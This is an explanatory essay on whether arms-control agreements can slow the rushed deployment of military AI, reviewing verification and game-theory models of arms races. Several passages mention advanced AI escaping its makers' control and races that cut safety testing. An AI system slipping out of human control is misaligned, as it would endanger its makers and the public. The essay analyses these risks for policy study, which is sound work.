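# Arms-control agreements and the race to deploy military AI

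## The basic ideas of arms races, arms control and military AI

Arms-control agreements are commitments between states, binding or not, to limit the development, testing, fielding or use of a kind of weapon. Governments have made them for weapons such as warships, nuclear missiles, poison gas and landmines, and for about a decade diplomats and researchers have debated whether they could also restrain the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). One argument for them is that a state has less reason to rush its own AI weapons into service if it can see its rivals holding back. No binding and verified limit on military AI exists, so researchers must use theory, experiments and the record of agreements on other weapons to judge whether one would have this effect.

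Suppose two rival states have each built drones that can search an area, pick out targets and attack them without asking an operator. Neither state has finished testing its drones, which might mistake a civilian lorry for a missile launcher or behave unpredictably once the opponent jams their sensors. Each government would rather wait a year and complete the tests, but knows that if the other side fields working drones first, its own forces will spend that year at a disadvantage. Neither can see the other's schedule. A defence minister who guesses that the rival will go ahead may order the drones into service with the tests half done. If the rival's minister reasons the same way, both countries will have unreliable weapons and neither will have a lead. An agreement to wait would suit both, provided each could tell whether the other was keeping it.

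### Racing and the security dilemma

Drones of this kind are autonomous weapon systems, meaning that once activated, they select and engage targets without further human intervention. A state is racing when it develops or fields weapons faster, or with less testing, because of what a rival is doing or seems likely to do. A government that skips tests to meet a budget deadline is not racing, though its weapons may be just as dangerous, and a promise from a rival would do little to slow it down.

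Pre-emptive deployment means fielding a weapon early because a state expects a rival to field it. It is easy to confuse with pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes first because it believes an opponent is about to strike. A state can do either without the other, for example by attacking pre-emptively with weapons it has owned for decades. Fast new weapons may well make a first strike more tempting in a crisis. Still, a treaty that delays fielding and a promise not to strike first are separate commitments, and neither implies the other.

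The two ministers are caught in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, borrows the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and applies it to the speed of both battle and procurement. He quotes Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors' machines made decisions faster than its own teams of humans and machines, even if they made bad ones. A state that automates to keep up gives its rival a reason to automate further, and the fighting may eventually become too fast for people to control. In procurement, Scharre fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, with militaries fielding accident-prone systems in order to be first. He doubts that the competition is an arms race in the scholarly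 sense, but states can cut testing short without spending much.

Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming against a rival is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response. But the response can also cancel the gain or leave both sides worse off. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. The weapons increased suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant military advantage.

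Belief in a race can become official policy. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. These orders do not prove that anyone has fielded an unsafe system. The memorandum refers to adversaries in general without naming a particular rival, and it attributes much of the pace to commercial innovation in the US, which an agreement with one foreign government would not affect.

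### What military AI covers

Military AI is a loose label for several technologies. Autonomous weapons are the best known. Targeting-support software sifts sensor data and proposes targets, leaving the decision to strike to a person. Command systems direct whole forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe contractors' products that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They also point out that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks extends to nuclear command and control. Cyber tools find and exploit weaknesses in an opponent's computers. General-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, are also used in defence work. The Department of War wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of public release,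 and intends to give some three million civilian and military staff access to them.

A limit on one of these would barely affect the others. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that proposes targets to an officer who approves each in a few seconds, although the results on the battlefield could be much the same. A cap on the number of drones would limit hardware, but a software update can still change what the existing drones do. Scharre likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and observes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles.

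Two properties make some of these technologies harder to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. Integration is how deeply a technology is woven into a state's armed forces and civilian economy. A drone with a warhead is fairly easy to tell from a civilian drone, but a language model that drafts both supply orders and strike plans at a base is hard to tell from a civilian model. An army that has come to rely on the model for both tasks will also be reluctant to let foreigners examine it.

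### Arms control as cooperation between potential enemies

The modern theory of arms control dates from around 1960, when strategists had tired of fruitless talks on general disarmament. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave it a classic statement in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Two hostile powers can both lose from a war that neither wants, and from paying for weapons that cancel each other out. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), Schelling used game theory to make the same point, writing that military preparations are not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. From this he and Halperin drew three aims for arms control, which are to reduce the likelihood of war, to reduce the political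 and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it comes (Larsen, *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, 2009).

On this view, rivals can reach an agreement while they are still hostile to each other. Larsen explains that earlier theorists expected political tension to ease before any serious agreement, whereas the new theorists held that a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was enough to start from. An agreement also does not have to reduce the number of weapons, and may even allow more of some weapon if that makes a crisis less likely to end in war. In the drone case, the two states could field every drone they have planned and agree only to finish certain tests first.

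Larsen calls arms control a "high-stakes gamble" because a state that enters an agreement makes its security depend partly on the cooperation of a prospective adversary. Fujimoto and Benz use the term "arms control" more broadly than Larsen does. Their prominent example for military AI is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. This regime relies on deterrence by threat and does not require any state to commit to a limit.

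Arms-control agreements can limit the development, number, deployment or use of weapons. Limits on development or testing act earliest, so a violation gives the other side the most warning, but research is also the easiest activity to hide or to explain as civilian. Limits on numbers suit objects that inspectors can count, like the missile launchers that the United States and the Soviet Union froze in 1972. Limits on deployment govern where or whether a state puts a weapon into service. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Limits on use, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on gas warfare, apply only once fighting starts. A state that has promised only not to use its autonomous drones may still keep thousands of them ready, and a nervous neighbour will plan for them. A ban on use is therefore probably the weakest remedy for pre-emptive deployment,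 unless the promise is so credible that the stockpile no longer matters.

Arms-control agreements also differ in legal force. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in many countries the legislature must approve it, while a political pledge is not legally binding. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, notes that governments like "politically binding" commitments because they are easier to negotiate, avoid ratification battles and supposedly need no rigorous verification. But the lack of verification is a drawback if the purpose is to reassure a rival. Confidence-building measures are less demanding still. Fujimoto and Benz define them as measures that reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits. For example, two states might tell each other how they test their drones, or announce exercises in advance, while each remains free to field whatever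 it wants.

### How an agreement could slow deployment

For an agreement to curb pre-emptive deployment, several things have to happen in order:

1. States make an agreement.
2. Compliance becomes visible.
3. Each government changes what it expects of its rival.
4. The gain from fielding early falls.
5. Deployment slows.

States may fail to agree on a limit in the first place. They have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one member can block a text. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement of November 2026, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. States may also agree on a limit that doesn't cover what matters.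 If two rivals cap their drones but not their targeting software, they may compete on the software instead.

States check compliance with an arms-control agreement through monitoring and verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping the agreement. Much of the information comes from national technical means, the satellites and other systems that a state operates without the other side's help. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes verification as a process that starts with treaty language defining what is allowed. Monitoring and analysis follow, then an evaluation that is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", and finally a decision about what to do if something looks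 wrong. The briefing also warns that monitoring designed for one agreement may be of no use for another. Inspectors who know how to count launchers do not necessarily know how to examine code.

Ifft points out that inspectors who find a forbidden weapon can confidently report a breach, but inspectors who find nothing should be careful about certifying that a state has complied. They may have visited the wrong site, or the right site on the wrong day. Yet the worried defence minister needs evidence of compliance to be reassured. More access would help, but states face a transparency–security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. For example, a government that opened its drones' software to inspection might show that a human must approve each strike, but also reveal how to fool the sensors.

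Even good evidence may not change what a government expects, so the same satellite photograph can reassure one government and alarm another. During the Cold War, Ifft writes, some officials and commentators saw violations where there were none, mistaking earthquakes for nuclear tests. He thinks the opposite problem came later, a reluctance to face inconvenient violations. Governments also have to consider whether a rival that complies today is preparing for breakout, which means leaving an agreement or secretly violating it to gain a lead. Such preparation is sometimes legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them.

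Whether an agreement reduces the gain from fielding weapons early depends on how much damage a rival could do by breaking out of it before the other side caught up. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and losing the chance to offset it. The United States has traditionally called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. If a rival could switch its drones to full autonomy overnight, even prompt detection might come too late, and a cautious state would want its own drones in service already. A state might also want to field weapons early because of a third country outside the agreement, or to exploit its rival's restraint, since some governments gain most from fielding a weapon when nobody else has it.

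Reassuring armed forces about a rival may not stop them from skipping tests if they are rushing for other reasons. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its managers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows, as Scharre argues, that militaries will take such risks with new technology, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which a rival's promise would not have moved. If armed forces rush AI into service because budgets expire or vendors release new models every few months, they could still leave tests undone after an agreement had reassured them about their rivals.

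### The missing counterfactual

Suppose two states sign an agreement and both then field fewer weapons than observers had feared. The agreement may have caused the restraint, or it may have recorded a decision both governments had already made. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the governments would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, disputed the work of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds that an orchestra with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than a well-funded one, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money.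 She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestra now plays easier pieces. States similarly choose which treaties to pursue, and will rarely negotiate at length over one that they expect someone to break.

Their remedy is to ask how deep an agreement is, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a simple model of tariff cuts, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring it takes longer punishment. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, while the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. Governments that cannot or will not punish cheats therefore tend to sign shallow agreements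 and comply with them.

By this measure, some famous arms treaties look modest. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides already planned. The later START treaty looked deeper on paper, with a 40 per cent cut in warheads, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep because the obvious baseline is the Soviet build-up and the Soviet state had ceased to exist. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was among the most ambitious arms-control agreements ever made, yet its parties broke it repeatedly. A treaty that is often broken can therefore have much more effect than one with a high rate of compliance.

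Downs and colleagues suggest estimating the missing baseline from either the situation when states sign or the trend in the years before. They admit that both methods are crude, and they would be cruder still for military AI because outsiders can neither count the systems in service nor trust that the earlier trend would have continued. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If states seek agreements chiefly when a rivalry is getting worse, deployment may speed up after they sign, though less than it would have without the agreement, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the agreement look like a failure.

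Some of the steps by which an agreement could slow deployment are easier to document than the slowdown itself. Researchers can use archives and interviews to learn what officials believed about a rival's programme before and after an agreement, and whether anyone changed a test schedule because of it. If an agreement changed neither beliefs nor schedules, it probably did not slow deployment, even if the parties fully complied.

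## What game theory says about expecting a rival to hold back

An arms-control agreement can work through expectations only if expecting a rival to hold back gives a government less reason to deploy. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this is the case. It depends mostly on how much a government would gain by deploying a weapon when its rival does not, and on how bad the outcome would be if both deployed it. The earliest mathematical model of an arms race could not address this question because it did not represent governments as making choices.

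### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the result, a pair of equations for the arms of two countries, x and y, over time t:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each line gives the rate at which one country's arms grow. The term ky is the first country's reaction to the second's arms, so a larger k means the first builds more for each weapon the second has. The term −ax is "fatigue", the amount by which a country's existing arms slow further building, for example because they cost money to keep. The constant g is "grievance", a reason to arm that would remain even if neither side had any weapons. The letters l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and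 g.

Arms settle at a steady level if the product of the two fatigue coefficients, ab, is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients, kl. With both fatigue coefficients at 2, both reaction coefficients at 1 and both grievances at 10, each country stops at 10 units of arms. If the reaction coefficients rise to 3, both countries' arms grow without limit. In this model, an agreement could therefore stop a race by making each side react less strongly to the other. Smith adds that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair would be stable on its own, which is a problem for military AI because many states are developing it at once.

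Richardson wrote that his equations only describe how people would behave "if they did not stop to think". The two countries in the model respond automatically, hold no beliefs about what the other will do next year, and cannot attack, so the equations give no reason why a promise should lower k. Smith reports limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this type. In one of the better-supported cases, India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Fast growth on both sides can equally come from pressures inside each country or from a shared fear of a third country.

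Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, adds back the choices and the possibility of attack. In his simplest version, two equal states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack, and an attacker wins if it has a large enough advantage in numbers. They build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, they stop at one unit each. If it needs only one and a half times as many, they stop at three each. The race ends without an agreement, and an agreement that set the limit too low could do harm, because a single weapon built in secret would defeat a state that had none. But Fearon's two states know each other's aims, so neither needs reassurance. A simpler model with only one decision helps show what reassurance could do.

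### Payoffs and beliefs

The two governments with half-tested drones can each hold back or deploy, and neither can see the other's decision before making its own. The table gives one government's payoffs in four versions of this choice, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance of detection | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
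| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It deploys alone | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both deploy | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| It should hold back if the chance that its rival does so is | above 2/3 | (never) | above 2/3 | below 2/3 |

In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to arm if the other arms. Holding back yields 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4p, where p is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Deploying yields 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which is when p is above two-thirds.

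A government that sees a 0.5 probability of its rival holding back expects a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from deploying. So it deploys, even though it would most like both sides to hold back. If an agreement raises that probability to 0.8 without changing the payoffs, the expected values become 3.2 and 2.8, and the government holds back. An equally large rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would not change its decision, because deploying would still have the higher expected payoff. An agreement may therefore visibly improve trust between two rivals and still leave them racing.

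If the payoff for deploying alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first state to field working drones could settle a border dispute on its own terms, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by arming whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. Deploying is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from waiting for any p between 0 and 1. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by deploying and 4 by waiting, so a treaty that offers only reassurance will fail.

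The risk of detection can make restraint worthwhile. If the rival notices the deployment in time and fields its own drones in response, the government that cheated gets 2 instead of 5. With a chance q of being caught, cheating on a rival that complies is worth 5 − 3q on average, compared with 4 for restraint. To deter cheating, q must therefore be at least one-third, and higher if the government doubts that its rival is complying.

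Detection also protects a government that holds back, since it may catch its rival cheating and get 2 instead of 0. At a detection chance of one-half, deploying alone is worth 3.5 on average and holding back alone is worth 1. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma, where trust made no difference, into a trust dilemma with the same threshold of two-thirds as before. This calculation treats inspections as free and assumes that the response always comes within the response window.

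Greater fear of mutual deployment can reverse the effect of trust. Suppose two opposing fleets of autonomous drones would be likely to start an accidental war, so that both sides deploying is worth −2 to each, less than holding back while the rival deploys. Game theorists call this game chicken. A government that puts p, the chance that its rival holds back, at 0.5 expects 2 from holding back and 1.5 from deploying, so it holds back. At 0.8 it expects 3.2 from holding back and 3.6 from deploying, so it deploys. The same increase in trust that stopped the race in the trust dilemma now tempts the government to exploit its rival's restraint. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive conditions for the two patterns from a bargaining game. Toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other if conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage,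 and discourages it otherwise.

### How a small fear can become a certain race

These examples take the belief p as given. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by the same economists (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), models how two governments that both want peace might come to expect each other to arm. Each government privately knows how much of a burden arming would be, in money or in political trouble. Nearly all governments would prefer that nobody armed, but for a few the burden is so light that they would arm whatever the other side did.

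Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 10 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.4 if it arms alone, and that its cost of arming is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. The 5 per cent of governments with a cost below 0.4 will always arm. Every government must therefore allow for a 5 per cent chance of an armed rival, which makes arming worthwhile at any cost below 0.88, or for 11 per cent of governments. Rivals can work this out too, and against an 11 per cent chance of an armed opponent 18 per cent of governments will arm, then 27 per cent. After eight rounds of this reasoning every government arms, even if each is 95 per cent sure that the other has no wish for a race.

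Arming spreads to every government if, for every possible cost of arming, the share of governments with a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least as large as that cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds when there is always another group of governments only slightly less willing to arm than the last. If nearly all costs in the example lay between 4 and 8, the committed 5 per cent would frighten almost no other governments into arming, and the spread would stop at once.

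The process also depends on each government being unsure about the other. If everyone knew that one government had a cost above 0.88, that government could hold back despite a 5 per cent risk. Its rival, knowing this, could also hold back unless it was one of the few committed governments. A state might therefore calm a rivalry by making its reluctance plain, for instance through a public budget or an open debate in its legislature, even if it learned nothing about the other side.

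Baliga and Sjöström then ask whether talk can prevent the race. They treat an arms-control treaty without an enforcer as "pure cheap-talk", statements that have no direct consequences and bind nobody. Every government wants its rival to disarm, so one would expect them all to claim to be peaceful and to be ignored. If tough governments are simply supposed to announce that they are hawks and mild ones that they are doves, the arrangement does collapse and the race is certain.

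A less obvious arrangement still works. Governments with middling costs of arming say they are hawks, while both the mildest and the most aggressive governments say they are doves. If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, because each has shown that it is tough but not committed to arming. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the mild ones hold back and the aggressive ones arm in secret. The middling governments accept more races in return for knowing what the other side will do. Because they identify themselves as hawks, fear no longer spreads through them to the mild governments. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

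This is somewhat encouraging for military AI, since even a non-binding declaration could matter. But talk never reveals which state is aggressive, because an aggressive state claims to be a dove like everyone else. Baliga and Sjöström point to the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to the limit. Their game also has other solutions, including one in which governments ignore the messages, and the model does not guarantee that they will settle on the one in which talk helps. Talk is useful only because most pairs of governments in the model are in a trust dilemma, and it is useless where both are known to gain by arming whatever the other does.

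### Which game is the AI race?

A lot depends on which game governments are in, and writers on AI disagree about that. Much of the dispute concerns future systems far more powerful than today's autonomous weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, discuss a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant the premises of those who want the United States to race, which are that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

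They argue that these premises make the race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent would soon be worthless might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country, which in the United States could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

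On this account even the winner would be worse off than under mutual restraint, so the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone (their printed table fits their argument only if one reads the second player's payoff first). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. This is why they think verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on assuming that a rival is racing or soon will be. Without that assumption, a state has no urgent need to race.

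Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two competing economies gets a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the intensity of the rivalry. If work on safety slows the growth of capability, an economy that pauses for safety lowers its own payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut safety to the lowest level they can tolerate. Catalini and colleagues consider slowing automation "a futile goal", given the incentives across firms and nations.

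The two accounts differ over whether a government weighs the danger of its own system when it decides whether to race. Katzke and Futerman count that danger in full. The security payoff in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has no term for safety, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is "immediate" while the risk from a misaligned system is "prospective". By itself, that formula yields a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. If ψ is 0.5 and both countries double their capability from 1 to 2, each payoff rises from 0.5 to 1, so both are better off for having raced. When ψ is 1 or less, any reason to regret the race must come from the danger the formula omits.

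In the table's prisoner's dilemma, deploying alone is worth 5 if all goes well. If the government also sees a chance r that its own system will cause a disaster worth 0, deploying alone is worth 5(1 − r), which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once r exceeds one-fifth. Two governments that both put r at 0.3 can still be in different games. One that gives a future disaster full weight is in a trust dilemma, while one that gives it half weight acts as if r were 0.15 and still prefers deploying alone to mutual restraint.

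A rival may not hold back even if it pays full attention to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race to AGI even though they expect a net loss, because leading is still better for them than following. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This is the same objection the prisoner's dilemma raises, and it would need the same remedy, a change in what a state gains by moving first.

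The case for a trust dilemma applies only weakly to ordinary military AI. Half-tested drones can hit their owner's troops or start an unwanted fight, which gives a prudent government a reason not to deploy early, but few governments would see them as a threat to their own survival. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it will be deeply integrated into both. They make an exception for superintelligence partly because they expect it to require enormous data centres that satellites can see. But a lead in drones is less valuable than a lead in superintelligence, so the temptation to deploy alone may be weaker too. Whether rivals face a trust dilemma probably depends on the weapon and on the rivals.

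### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that better information about a rival can increase the risk of an accident. In the games discussed so far, such information looked helpful or at worst useless, except in chicken. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad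 as a disaster.

The race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when teams know nothing, 33 per cent when each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. With half the enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, with a risk of 42 per cent rather than 56 per cent.

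A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks whenever the second is close behind, regardless of how capable both teams are. Under maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Public capabilities are therefore more dangerous than private ones when enmity is high or when capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and less dangerous when enmity and the relative importance of capability are both low.

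In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its race between two states, a quantity called decisiveness determines how reliably a small lead produces victory. A lead of 0.1 gives the state in front a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, states see no point in sacrificing safety for a small lead. In the worked example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge discourages a state that learns it is far behind, but it also shows two closely matched states that they are nearly level, and if decisiveness is high both then cut safety steeply.

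Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing what it had, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable disclosure might have prevented much of that build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it pushed the United States into a hurried space programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to fit the model, and the examples mostly show states building faster or building more, with little direct evidence about safety. They still make it plausible that openness can ease some rivalries and intensify others.

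In the basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but two rival states could both field unreliable drones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's system also adds to the risk, both states invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

Neither model includes an agreement, and the information in both concerns how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that where agreements are possible, states can use what they learn to make their own restraint depend on the other's, which may leave both better off. They also suggest using disclosure to identify states with no real chance of winning the race and offering them something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one technology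 and the leader shares other discoveries, and finds that the pact is sometimes self-enforcing.

What inspectors report therefore matters as well as how much they see. If two governments have agreed to finish certain tests before fielding their drones, each needs to know whether the other has finished them, but not how well the other's drones performed. Publishing results that showed the two sides were nearly equal could give both another reason to hurry.

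## What game theory says about monitoring and time to respond

Rivals rarely welcome inspectors, even if monitoring can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which trust is worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, largely without agreed limits. Two rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would give them and save the cost of the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its bases and factories to inspectors. They put more weight on the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that would reassure a rival also shows the rival where to strike.

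### An agreement without inspectors

Their model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something worth 1 per period, such as the income of a province. B can arm, and A can monitor B. (An extension in which both can arm gives similar results.) Each period has four steps:

1. A offers B a share of the income, or takes a costly action against B, such as a war, a limited strike or a build-up of its own arms.
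2. B opens or closes its territory to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in a new weapon, which may or may not be ready by the next period.
4. A receives evidence about whether B invested. The evidence can miss an investment but never points to one that did not happen.

Once B has the weapon, A knows it and has to offer B more to avoid a conflict. B therefore invests in the weapon unless it has a reason not to, and A either accepts this or goes to war to stop it. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share of the income in return for restraint and withdraws the extra share if it catches B investing. Both can gain because neither has to pay for weapons or a war.

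Suppose B admits no inspectors, so that A relies on spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight both states give to the next period's payoffs relative to this period's.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet produced it.
- k is the cost to B of one period of investment.
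- S is the surplus, the amount the two states together gain from having a deal. It is also the largest reward A can offer.
- W is B's payoff once it has the weapon, and V is its payoff if A catches it and ends the deal.

The right-hand side measures B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B risks by cheating, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the investment or by seeing the weapon once it appears.

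With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 1 and W − V = 6, the right-hand side is −0.2 + 0.57 = 0.37 and the left-hand side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. A deal is possible if τ, A's chance of detecting an unfinished weapon in each period, is at least about 0.32. At that threshold, A would miss the cheating in most periods but still deter B, because the weapon takes ten periods on average to finish and B would risk detection in each one.

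Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it varies widely by weapon. If W − V were 4 instead of 6, a detection chance of 0.10 would be enough. They therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less to a state that already has a hundred. If B could build twice as fast, with λ at 0.2, the necessary chance would rise to 0.99. At λ = 1, τ drops out of the inequality, and better detection does not deter B because the weapon is certain to be ready before A can react.

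Coe and Vaynman set that extreme case aside by assuming that periods are short and that little arming can succeed in any one period. The assumption fits battleships better than it fits a software update that makes a fleet of drones autonomous overnight. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

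### What inspectors learn besides compliance

If spies and satellites are not enough, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. B would have no reason to refuse if the inspectors learned only whether it was building the weapon. Coe and Vaynman show that, in that case, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors may also learn how a base is defended, what condition its equipment is in and who might be willing to spy, all of which would help A in a later conflict.

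A deal with inspections must therefore meet two conditions. To deter secret cheating, the earlier inequality has to hold with the higher τ that inspections provide, and with S and V recalculated because A might punish B by attacking while it still has access. The other condition is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where X is A's payoff from a conflict that starts while B is open to inspection, and V is still B's payoff without a deal when it is closed. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed income over time. A must prefer the deal to attacking with what it has learned, B must prefer it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and the income has to be large enough to satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting ceiling on access the security requirement.

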